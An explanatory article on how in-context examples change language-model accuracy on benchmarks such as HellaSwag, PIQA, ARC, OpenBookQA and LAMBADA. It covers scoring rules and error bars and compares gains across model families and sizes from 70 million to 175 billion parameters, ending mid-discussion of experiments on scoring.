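# How in-context examples change accuracy in small and large language models

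## What few-shot gain means and how multiple-choice benchmarks measure it

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the stored numbers that determine these probabilities. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. A model can answer a question or finish a story by continuing text one token at a time. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue.

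In-context learning means changing what a model does by putting information about the task into the prompt, most often a few solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into wide use with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. The paper contrasts in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which developers update the model's weights on a data set for one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the examples have no effect on a later prompt that omits them. The word "learning" is loose here, since Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model picks up a new task from the examples or only recognises one that its training had already covered.

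### Zero-shot, few-shot and the gain between them

An in-context example, or shot, is a solved sample of the task that stands in the prompt before the question. Papers also say "demonstration" or "exemplar". A zero-shot test uses no in-context examples and a k-shot test uses k of them. Here is a zero-shot prompt for a question from a school science exam:

```
Question: Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?
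Answer:
```

A two-shot prompt for the same question puts two solved questions in front of it:

```
Question: What is a worldwide increase in temperature called?
Answer: global warming

Question: Which element makes up most of the air we breathe?
Answer: nitrogen

Question: Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?
Answer:
```

The two examples show that the subject is school science and that an answer is a word or two, with no explanation or further question after it, but they contain no facts about minerals.

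Few-shot gain is the accuracy with k examples minus the accuracy with none, in percentage points:

gain = accuracy(k-shot) − accuracy(zero-shot)

A model that rises from 30% to 33% has a gain of 3 points. The gain is negative when examples hurt.

The definition leaves several choices to whoever runs the test. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit, and drew a new random set from the task's training questions for each test question. On some tasks they also added an instruction in plain English, so a zero-shot prompt can still describe the task.

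Few-shot gain also depends on the kind of model. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They can then train it further to follow instructions or hold a conversation, which produces an instruction-tuned model like those behind chat assistants. Because a base model only continues text, a bare question gives it little indication that a short answer should follow. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, tested base models except where developers had released only an instruction-tuned version. The survey's upper limit is a common-sense boundary for "small", because in September 2024 models with 7 billion parameters still ran mostly in data centres and not on phones.

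### Six benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share of those questions a model answers correctly. Most of the evidence on few-shot gain comes from six benchmarks.

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the openings from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, had a language model write the wrong endings, and kept those that fooled a second model but not human checkers. In one item, a woman and a girl are making cake pops in a kitchen, and the text breaks off after "They". The right ending is "bake them, then frost and decorate", and a wrong one is "taste them as they place them on plates". People choose the right ending 95.6% of the time.

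PIQA tests practical physical knowledge. Each item gives a goal and two solutions, one of them wrong. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) found in *PIQA* that the two solutions differ by only one or two words in roughly 60% of items. For example, one goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are to blow into either a tin can or a trash bag and then tie it with a rubber band. People score 94.9%.

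ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are two parts of one collection. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered 7,787 science questions from exams for pupils of about 8 to 13 and ran two simple programs on them. One program searched a large body of web text for a sentence that stated the answer. The other measured how often the words of the question and of each option occur close together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into ARC-Challenge, and all the others went into ARC-Easy. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is an easy item, since many web sentences link barometers with pressure. The mineral question in the prompts above is a challenge item. Its answer is luster, but "mineral" often appears near "hardness", which is one of the wrong options. The "Challenge" label therefore means that simple word-matching programs got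 the question wrong in 2018. The two sets have almost the same mix of grade levels.

OpenBookQA also covers elementary science, but each question requires combining a textbook fact with ordinary knowledge. For *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues had crowd workers write the questions from a "book" of 1,326 facts. One question is which of four things would let the most heat through. The answer is a steel spoon, and the other options include a pair of jeans and a cotton hat. Human accuracy is close to 92%. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the questions without the facts from the book.

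LAMBADA has no answer options. The model must produce the last word of a passage from an unpublished novel. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one, the narrator enjoys toast, fruit and cold water under a tree, and the passage ends "It almost made up for the lack of", with "coffee" as the missing word. Brown and colleagues presented the passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise in their few-shot prompts but not in their zero-shot prompts, so the difference between the two scores reflects the change in format as well as the added examples.

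| Benchmark | Options per question | Test questions | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | about 10,000 | 25% |
| PIQA | 2 | about 3,000 | 50% |
| ARC-Easy | 3 to 5, usually 4 | 2,376 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 to 5, usually 4 | 1,172 | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 500 | 25% |
| LAMBADA | none | 5,153 | 0% to 7% |

The chance score is the accuracy expected from random guessing. An accuracy of 55% is barely above the 50% chance score on PIQA, but more than double the chance score on ARC-Challenge. On LAMBADA, the chance score depends on how one guesses. A random word from the vocabulary is right 0% of the time, a random word from the passage 1.6%, and a random capitalised word from the passage 7.3%. The last figure is highest because many of the missing words are names.

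### Three scoring rules, one question

A base model gives only probabilities for the next token, so the tester needs a rule for turning them into a choice among the options. For base models, *Global PIQA* (2025), a successor to PIQA in more than 100 languages, compares the probabilities of the options. Instruction-tuned models can write out an answer, and the benchmark scores them by matching their written answers.

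The invented log-probabilities below show how much a model's selected answer can depend on the selection rule. The question, from ARC-Challenge, asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when a boy rubs his hands together. The right answer is dry palms. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. Bold marks the option that each rule selects.

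| Option | Tokens | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token | Log-probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. dry palms (correct) | 2 | **−6.4** | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| B. wet palms | 2 | −7.0 | −3.5 | **−1.1** |
| C. palms covered with oil | 4 | −9.2 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| D. palms covered with lotion | 4 | −8.8 | **−2.2** | −1.9 |

Continuation scoring places each option after the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

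log P(option | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. In the table that is "dry palms", which is correct. Papers often call this the cloze format. The prompt never contains the other options, so their order cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

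Every further token adds another negative number to the total, so raw totals can favour short options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes. Length normalisation divides the total by the option's length. "Palms covered with lotion" then scores −8.8 / 4 = −2.2 and "dry palms" scores −6.4 / 2 = −3.2, so the model now picks the lotion option, which is wrong. The correction can overshoot like this because the later words of a long phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average. Testers also disagree on the unit of length. Brown and colleagues divided by tokens, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* covers division by characters, and *Global PIQA* divides by bytes.

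Letter scoring lists the options in the prompt as A, B, C and D and compares only the probabilities of the four letters after "Answer:". The candidates are now all the same length, so the length bias disappears. In the invented case, the model gives the highest probability to B, "wet palms", which is another wrong answer. Letter scoring also requires the model to connect each letter with the text beside it, and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, calls the format unnatural for a model trained to predict the next word. Each in-context example in a lettered prompt shows the list of options and the letter of the correct one, so some of the gain under letter scoring may come from learning the format.

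Another variant of continuation scoring corrects for options that are probable whatever the question. It compares an option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral string such as "Answer:". Suppose the total log-probabilities after the neutral string are −9.9 for "dry palms", −9.7 for "wet palms", −11.5 for the oil and −10.4 for the lotion. The question raises the log-probability of "dry palms" by 3.5 and those of the other three options by 2.7, 2.3 and 1.6, so "dry palms" scores highest again. Brown and colleagues used this variant for ARC and OpenBookQA because it gave higher accuracy on the development questions, and used per-token scores for most other benchmarks.

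So the same model can be right or wrong on the same question with no change in its weights. *OLMES* concludes that a model's ARC-Challenge score is "generally uninterpretable" without the testing details, and experiments with real models confirm that the scoring rule matters. A few-shot gain is the difference between two such scores, so it depends on the testing details of both.

### How large a gain has to be

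Even with the rule fixed, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool, is then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. About 95% of the time the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

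For ARC-Challenge at 30% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,172) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval from 27.4% to 32.6%. This agrees with the interval of ±2.5 points that Clark and colleagues reported for guessing on the same set. HellaSwag has more than eight times as many questions, so its standard error at 50% accuracy is only about 0.5 points (√(0.50 × 0.50 / 10,042) = 0.0050). OpenBookQA has 500 questions and a standard error of 2.2 points at the same accuracy. A change of 2 points is therefore a clear signal on HellaSwag but well within the noise on OpenBookQA.

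A gain is the difference between two scores, and treating those scores as independent overstates its uncertainty because both runs use the same questions. Suppose a model gets 352 ARC-Challenge questions right with no examples (30.0%) and 387 right with five examples (33.0%). If the two runs had used different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.34² + 1.37²) = 1.9 points. The 95% interval for the gain would then run from −0.8 to +6.7 points, so we could not rule out that the examples had no effect.

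Both runs used the same questions, though, and most questions come out the same way each time. Hard ones stay wrong and easy ones stay right, and neither kind contributes to the difference. Suppose that the examples turned 95 wrong answers into right ones and 60 right answers into wrong ones, a net change of 35. The standard error of the gain is then

√(95 + 60 − 35² / 1,172) / 1,172 = 0.0106

or 1.1 points. The interval shrinks to between +0.9 and +5.1, which excludes zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this with school exams: a gap of ten points between two pupils means more if both sat the same paper, because an easier paper can no longer explain it.

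Miller gives a formula that needs only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the runs' right and wrong answers:

SE(gain) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

In the invented case r is about 0.7. Published tables rarely include r or the answers to individual questions. When they don't, Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For ARC-Challenge at 30% that is 1.3 points, so a gain below about 2.6 points from one run is weak evidence. The rule comes from pairs of different models, and two runs of one model may well agree more closely, so it probably overestimates the standard error of few-shot gain.

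Comparing answers question by question also reveals changes that don't show up in the total scores. A gain of zero could mean that the examples changed no answers, or that they corrected 200 and made 200 others wrong. None of these formulas accounts for chance in which examples are chosen. Repeating a test with the same prompts gives the same probabilities and so the same score, but a different set of examples can change the score.

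### Two puzzles

Lu and colleagues reported two results for small models that need explaining. First, examples clearly raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge but hardly changed it on HellaSwag and PIQA, and smaller models tended to gain less than larger ones. Second, accuracy fell in some small models, even though the only change to the prompt was the addition of correct solutions to similar questions.

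## Benchmark scores with and without examples, from 70 million to 175 billion parameters

### The survey's eight benchmarks

For their survey, Lu and colleagues took the model closest to 2 billion parameters from each of a range of families and tested it on eight benchmarks of commonsense and problem solving. Five examples raised accuracy by 2.1% on average. Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, gained the most at 4.8%, while LaMini, a family with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, lost more than 2%. The average combines clear gains on ARC-Challenge with scores on HellaSwag and PIQA that stayed flat however many examples the prompt contained. It also does not show that larger models gained more than smaller ones.

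According to the survey, the scores are flat because HellaSwag and PIQA are simpler than ARC-Challenge and so benefit less from examples. For LaMini, Lu and colleagues suggested overfitting, but benchmark scores alone cannot confirm it.

The result is hard to check because the scores for each benchmark appear only in a chart, and the text gives averages. The "2.1%" probably means percentage points, but it could also mean a proportional rise, which would be less than 1 point on a score of 45%.

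There are no error bars either. Averaging over eight benchmarks should reduce the noise from question sampling to roughly half a point per model, so LaMini's loss is probably not due to the particular questions sampled. It could still depend on which five examples were in the prompt.

A bigger problem is that the models differ in much more than size. Among the surveyed models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, the amount of training text ranges from 26 billion to 4.3 trillion tokens. A trend line through all the models therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Comparing models of different sizes that share one training recipe gives a cleaner test.

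### Pythia, OPT and Cerebras-GPT

In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) published the scores needed for that test. The paper introduced seven base models from the chip company Cerebras, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and compared them with the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI and the OPT family from Meta. The researchers ran the models through the same evaluation software with no examples and with five. The software scored continuations by their raw totals, without length normalisation.

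Pythia comes closest to a controlled experiment on model size. Its models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained them all on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The gains in the table below are the five-shot scores minus the zero-shot scores. The table includes WinoGrande, a two-option test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

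| Benchmark | 410M, 0 → 5 examples | Gain | 2.8B, 0 → 5 examples | Gain | 12B, 0 → 5 examples | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 33.3 → 33.3 | 0.0 | 45.1 → 44.8 | −0.3 | 50.5 → 50.6 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 66.8 → 66.9 | +0.1 | 73.7 → 73.8 | +0.1 | 76.1 → 75.9 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| WinoGrande | 53.0 → 52.2 | −0.8 | 61.2 → 62.1 | +0.9 | 64.5 → 66.2 | +1.7 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 50.4 → 52.6 | +2.2 | 62.9 → 67.3 | +4.4 | 70.0 → 73.1 | +3.1 | 1.0 |
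| ARC-Challenge | 21.3 → 22.9 | +1.6 | 28.8 → 32.8 | +4.0 | 33.6 → 38.3 | +4.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 17.8 → 18.8 | +1.0 | 22.0 → 25.4 | +3.4 | 28.4 → 32.2 | +3.8 | 1.9 |
| LAMBADA | 50.5 → 44.8 | −5.7 | 65.4 → 62.9 | −2.5 | 70.5 → 67.3 | −3.2 | 0.7 |

The last column gives the approximate standard error of each gain, estimated with Wang's rule of thumb. A gain smaller than twice its standard error is weak evidence.

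Accuracy on HellaSwag is flat, and with a standard error of half a point, a true gain much above 1 point is unlikely at any of the three sizes. The PIQA result is less precise, with a margin of about 2 points either way, so there could be a small real gain. On ARC-Challenge, the gains at 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters are at least three standard errors from zero, but the 1.6-point gain at 410 million is not distinguishable from zero. The three OpenBookQA gains are all positive, but none is distinguishable from zero on its own.

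The smallest of these models, Pythia 410M, also scores below the 25% chance level on ARC-Challenge (21.3%) and OpenBookQA (17.8%) without examples, and it stays below 25% on both with five. This is probably because raw totals favour short options, since length normalisation lifts the OpenBookQA scores of the Cerebras-GPT models above 25%. A gain that leaves a model below chance is poor evidence that examples help it with science questions.

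EleutherAI also trained the Pythia family a second time, on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. This gives a rough replication and extends the range down to 70 million parameters. The table shows only the gains.

| Benchmark | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
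| PIQA | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.1 | +2.1 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +3.5 | +1.9 | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.2 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +4.5 |
| OpenBookQA | +1.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +5.0 | +5.6 | +4.6 |
| LAMBADA | −6.5 | −6.1 | −5.8 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.6 |

Examples barely change HellaSwag scores at any of the eight sizes. The gains on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA tend to grow with size, but unevenly, and individual results are noisy. At 2.8 billion parameters, examples raised the ARC-Easy score by 1.9 points here and by 4.4 points in the original family, though the two models differ only in whether their training text contained duplicates. A 2-point difference between two models' gains on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence, and the trend across all sizes is more reliable. On ARC-Challenge,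 the largest model gained 4.3 points more than the smallest, with a standard error of about 1.8.

The results for the original Pythia 2.8B also show that an average few-shot gain depends partly on which benchmarks are included. The model's mean gain over the six benchmarks other than LAMBADA is 2.1 points, the same figure that Lu and colleagues reported for their models. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA barely changed, while scores on three science benchmarks rose by between 3.4 and 4.4 points. Including LAMBADA lowers the mean gain to 1.4 points.

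OPT and Cerebras-GPT show the same order of benchmarks as Pythia, with different amounts of gain:

| Benchmark | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B | Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | Pythia 12B | OPT 13B | Cerebras-GPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| PIQA | +0.1 | +1.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | +4.4 | +4.2 | +1.9 | +3.1 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | +4.0 | +3.7 | +2.1 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +3.1 |
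| OpenBookQA | +3.4 | +2.6 | +1.8 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +3.2 |
| LAMBADA | −2.5 | −3.4 | −8.0 | −3.2 | −0.9 | −4.1 |

At about 2.7 billion parameters, the Cerebras-GPT model gained roughly half as much as the Pythia and OPT models on the science benchmarks and lost more than twice as much on LAMBADA. Cerebras trained its models on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 53 billion tokens at this size, far fewer than the Pythia and OPT models had. At 13 billion parameters, the same ratio gives 257 billion tokens, close to Pythia's 300 billion, and the gains are much closer too. This suggests that the gain does not depend on parameter count alone, but the evidence is not firm because there is only one model per cell.

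OPT's HellaSwag scores are identical to three decimals with and without examples at all three sizes, including the 6.7-billion-parameter model that the table leaves out. Scores in the other families usually changed by a few tenths of a point, so the match may be a copying error in the published tables. The Pythia and Cerebras-GPT scores support the HellaSwag result without OPT.

The one clear exception to the flat line is GPT-J, an EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters, which fell from 51.8% to 49.4% on HellaSwag, a drop of almost five standard errors. Dey and colleagues do not discuss the drop. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from the same group, gained 0.3 points.

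Examples also appear to harm some small models other than LaMini. On the science questions in ARC-Easy, the 111-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT fell from 38.0% without examples to 35.6% with them, a drop of a little over two standard errors.

### A ceiling does not explain HellaSwag

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy for a model that its score has little room to rise. If scores on HellaSwag and PIQA were flat because the benchmarks are simple, a ceiling effect would be the most obvious mechanism.

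On HellaSwag, the lack of improvement can't be explained by scores that were already near the maximum. Pythia 410M scores 33.3% without examples, which is 8 points above chance and 62 points below the human score of 95.6%, and five examples add nothing. The larger Pythia models start at 45% and 50%, and their scores don't change either. PIQA is less clear-cut, since a model that starts at 76% on a two-option test is nearer to the human score of 94.9%. However, Pythia 410M starts at 66.8% and gains only 0.1 points.

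ARC-Easy is further evidence against the idea that a benchmark's simplicity keeps examples from changing its scores. Judged by accuracy, it is easier than HellaSwag for every Pythia model. Without examples, the 2.8-billion-parameter model gets 62.9% on ARC-Easy and 45.1% on HellaSwag. Five examples raised its ARC-Easy score by 4.4 points and lowered its HellaSwag score by 0.3 points. They also removed 12% of its errors on ARC-Easy (the error rate fell from 37.1% to 32.7%), compared with 6% on ARC-Challenge (from 71.2% to 67.2%).

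"Simpler" could also mean closer to what a base model does in training, regardless of the score. A HellaSwag item fits this description because it is a piece of everyday text with the ending cut off. Examples may then add no information about the task, and the zero-shot score may already reflect the model's ability, whether that score is 33% or 79%. Benchmark tables cannot test this version of the claim, because it predicts that examples do not change the score at any level of accuracy. Experiments that alter the scoring rule or the examples can test it.

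### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues trained eight models for the GPT-3 paper, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Their appendix lists zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores for every size. The few-shot prompts contain many more examples than the five Dey and colleagues used. The table shows the few-shot gain in points, with the number of examples the appendix lists for each benchmark in the second column.

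| Benchmark | Examples | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 20 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| PIQA | 50 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| StoryCloze | 70 | −1.0 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +3.0 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +4.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 50 | −0.9 | +4.5 | +5.1 | +5.3 | +3.9 | +5.6 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
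| ARC-Challenge | 50 | −1.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 100 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +2.6 | +4.8 | +5.2 | +7.8 |
| LAMBADA | 15 | −20.7 | −13.9 | +2.8 | −6.6 | +11.0 | +8.8 | +8.8 | +10.2 |

The column for the smallest model is unreliable. Its few-shot and one-shot scores are identical to the last digit on every benchmark except HellaSwag, six of the seven. Where they could, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of examples on development questions and used the number that scored best, which for this model may have been one. The losses in that column, including the 20.7 points on LAMBADA, therefore probably measure the effect of a single example.

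On HellaSwag, the gain from 20 examples stays between −0.5 and +0.4 points, about one standard error either way, while zero-shot accuracy climbs from 33.7% in the smallest model to 78.9% in the largest. This extends the evidence against a ceiling effect well beyond Pythia's range of sizes. A single example lowered accuracy at all eight sizes, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and 20 examples brought it back to about the zero-shot level. So the near-zero gain does not mean that examples leave the models' answers unchanged.

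StoryCloze, like HellaSwag, asks the model to choose the right ending to a short text. Each item is a five-sentence story with two possible final sentences. Adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3% and raised the largest model's from 83.2% to 87.7%. The gain almost always grows with model size, and from 1.3 billion parameters upward it is more than twice the standard error of about 1 point. The task of choosing an ending therefore cannot by itself explain HellaSwag's flat line.

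GPT-3's ARC results don't match the survey by Lu and colleagues, which singled out ARC-Challenge as the benchmark where examples clearly help. None of GPT-3's eight gains on ARC-Challenge reaches two standard errors. The largest model scored 51.4% without examples and 53.2% with one, but with 50 it scored only 0.1 points higher than with none. ARC-Easy, the easier set of science questions, gained more than ARC-Challenge at every size, and its gains were about four to five standard errors between 350 million and 13 billion parameters. The gains don't keep growing with size on either set.

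Differences in testing could account for some of this disagreement. For ARC, Brown and colleagues used the neutral-string correction, while Dey and colleagues used raw totals. Without examples, GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter model scores 38.0% on ARC-Challenge and Pythia 2.8B scores 28.8%. The correction may already give GPT-3 part of the gain that Pythia got from five examples. The number of examples also differs, and the two causes can't be separated using the published tables.

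OpenBookQA matches the survey's description better. Its gain rises from 1.4 points to 7.8, and at 175 billion parameters it is more than three standard errors above zero. PIQA's gain is near zero or slightly negative up to 6.7 billion parameters and slightly positive above that. The PIQA scores come from a development set of only 1,838 questions, so the results are compatible with no gain at any size.

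Brown and colleagues concluded from results on dozens of tasks that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size. Much of the support comes from tasks that look less like ordinary text. In one, the model must remove random symbols inserted into a word. Examples raised accuracy on this task from 0.05% to 6.6% at 2.7 billion parameters, from 0.9% to 27.3% at 13 billion and from 8.3% to 67.2% at 175 billion. On two-digit addition, examples added 8 points at 2.7 billion parameters and 40 points at 13 billion. Gains this large do not occur in the multiple-choice rows, where the model only ranks options that are already written out.

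A large gain can also come from a misleadingly low zero-shot score. In WiC, another benchmark in the appendix, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. All eight GPT-3 models scored 0% without examples and between 49.8% and 55.3% with 32 examples, a gain of about 50 points that left them near the 50% expected from guessing. Scoring zero on a two-way question suggests a mismatch between the prompt and the expected answer, which the examples repaired. The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in benchmarks where the zero-shot score looks normal, so a gain is hard to interpret without both accuracies.

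### LAMBADA depends on the prompt format

LAMBADA has the largest losses in the Pythia tables and the largest gains in the GPT-3 table. The prompt explains much of the difference.

A LAMBADA passage doesn't indicate that the next word must be the last one in the sentence, so a language model also assigns probability to plausible words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues therefore used a fill-in-the-blank format in their one-shot and few-shot prompts. In each example, an arrow and the missing word follow the blank, which shows that exactly one word belongs there.

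With this format, the 175-billion-parameter model rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several, while the smallest model fell from 42.7% to 22.0%. At every size, the one-shot score was below the zero-shot score. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. With several examples, the 760-million-parameter model gained 2.8 points, but the 1.3-billion model lost 6.6. Every model from 2.7 billion parameters upward gained at least 8.8 points.

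Dey and colleagues used a version of LAMBADA that OpenAI had prepared for GPT-2. They don't mention switching to fill-in-the-blank prompts for the five-shot runs, so their results are closer to a test of the examples alone. With five examples, accuracy fell at all eight sizes in the deduplicated Pythia family and all seven sizes in the Cerebras-GPT family. Most of the drops were at least three standard errors.

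In the deduplicated Pythia family, the loss from adding examples also shrinks at every step up in size, from 6.5 points at 70 million parameters to 1.6 at 12 billion. No other benchmark in these tables shows such a regular trend with size. The five unrelated passages placed before the test passage still lower the larger models' scores, but by less.

The survey's 12 data sets do not include LAMBADA, so it could not have shown this. Lu and colleagues reported that examples generally improved accuracy, and called LaMini the only notable exception. On a different set of benchmarks, five examples normally lower the accuracy of whole families of models, including some models with 12 billion parameters.

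### Newer small models

The model families in the tables so far date from 2020 to 2023. *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) adds a more recent family from Apple. Its four base models have 270 million to 3 billion parameters, and Apple trained each on 1.5 trillion tokens, five times as many as Pythia had. The researchers tested them on ARC-Challenge with 0 and 25 examples and on HellaSwag with 0 and 10, using length normalisation on both.

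| Model size | ARC-Challenge, 0 → 25 examples | Gain | HellaSwag, 0 → 10 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 26.45 → 27.65 | +1.20 | 46.71 → 47.15 | +0.44 |
| 450M | 27.56 → 30.20 | +2.64 | 53.97 → 53.86 | −0.11 |
| 1.1B | 32.34 → 36.69 | +4.35 | 64.81 → 65.71 | +0.90 |
| 3B | 35.58 → 42.24 | +6.66 | 72.44 → 73.28 | +0.84 |

This is the clearest support for the survey's pattern. The ARC-Challenge gain grows with each step up in model size, and the 3-billion model's gain is 5.5 points larger than the 270-million model's, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Examples barely change HellaSwag scores, with the two largest models gaining almost 1 point, a little under two standard errors.

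Mehta and colleagues ran the same tests on two other open model families and found that examples can raise HellaSwag scores in some small models. In MobiLlama, a set of small models trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, examples raised the score by 1.7 points at both 500 million and 800 million parameters, more than three standard errors each time, and by 1.1 points at 1.26 billion. These gains are small compared with those on ARC-Challenge.

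Scores both with and without examples are scarcer for models from 2025 and 2026, because many evaluations fix the number of examples and report one score per benchmark. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares models of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and both ARC sets. Its general benchmark table always uses five fixed examples, so readers can use it to rank the models but not to measure how much the examples improve accuracy.

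Recent studies that compare prompts with and without examples mostly use other tasks. *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested small models on assigning severity levels to entries in computer system logs. Examples improved accuracy for most of them. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored highest at 56.0%, substantially above its score without examples. Larger models did not always do better, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 43.3% and Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached 41.1%.

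Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 0% with examples in the same study. It took 39 seconds per log entry, compared with 0.2 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter version, because it wrote long, rambling text without a clear answer. Continuation scoring cannot produce this kind of failure because the model writes nothing and the option with the highest probability is taken as its answer. The zero shows that the model did not follow the required format, but does not measure how the examples affected its ability to classify logs.

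Examples can also hurt newer models, possibly by changing how they answer. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compared prompts with no examples and with three. With examples, accuracy on mathematics and science was notably worse, while question answering and summarising improved for most models. The proposed cause is that the examples showed only final answers, so models that would otherwise have written out intermediate steps may have copied the short format and lost the benefit of reasoning. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the tasks that got worse. It cannot explain the losses of the base models in the older tables, because those models were not writing out reasoning on multiple-choice questions.

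*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested small models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Examples generally improved scores, and the paper supported this with significance tests. The exception was a Mistral model that was already strong without examples. However, the paper compared each model's score without examples to its best score from any prompt, and picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain. If five prompt settings all had a true gain of zero and independent errors of 1 point, the best would still appear to gain about 1.2 points on average.

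*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on an artificial task. The models saw pairs of input and output strings of zeros and ones, and had to work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new input. Accuracy rose with model size and, apart from some dips in the smaller models, with the number of examples. The 14-billion-parameter model came close to 35% with 128 examples. Evo 2, a family of models trained on DNA sequences, passed 40% on the same task at both 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, with nearly identical curves for the two sizes. Models can get the rule only from the examples, whereas they may already have the answer to an ARC question from their training text. The size trend therefore cannot come from larger models storing more facts about the subject.

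## Experiments that change how answers are scored

HellaSwag scores may stay flat as examples are added because the items are so close to the text a base model trains on that solved examples add no new information. An exam question gives the model less indication of what should come next, because many things besides a short correct answer can follow a question on a web page. Researchers can test this explanation by keeping the model and questions fixed and changing the prompt format or the scoring rule.

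### Answers that are plausible on their own

The GPT-3 prompts fit the explanation. Brown and colleagues presented HellaSwag and PIQA as plain text to continue, but put ARC questions between the words "Question:" and "Answer:". *OLMES* also removes all such labels from HellaSwag under continuation scoring, to make the task more like pure language modelling.

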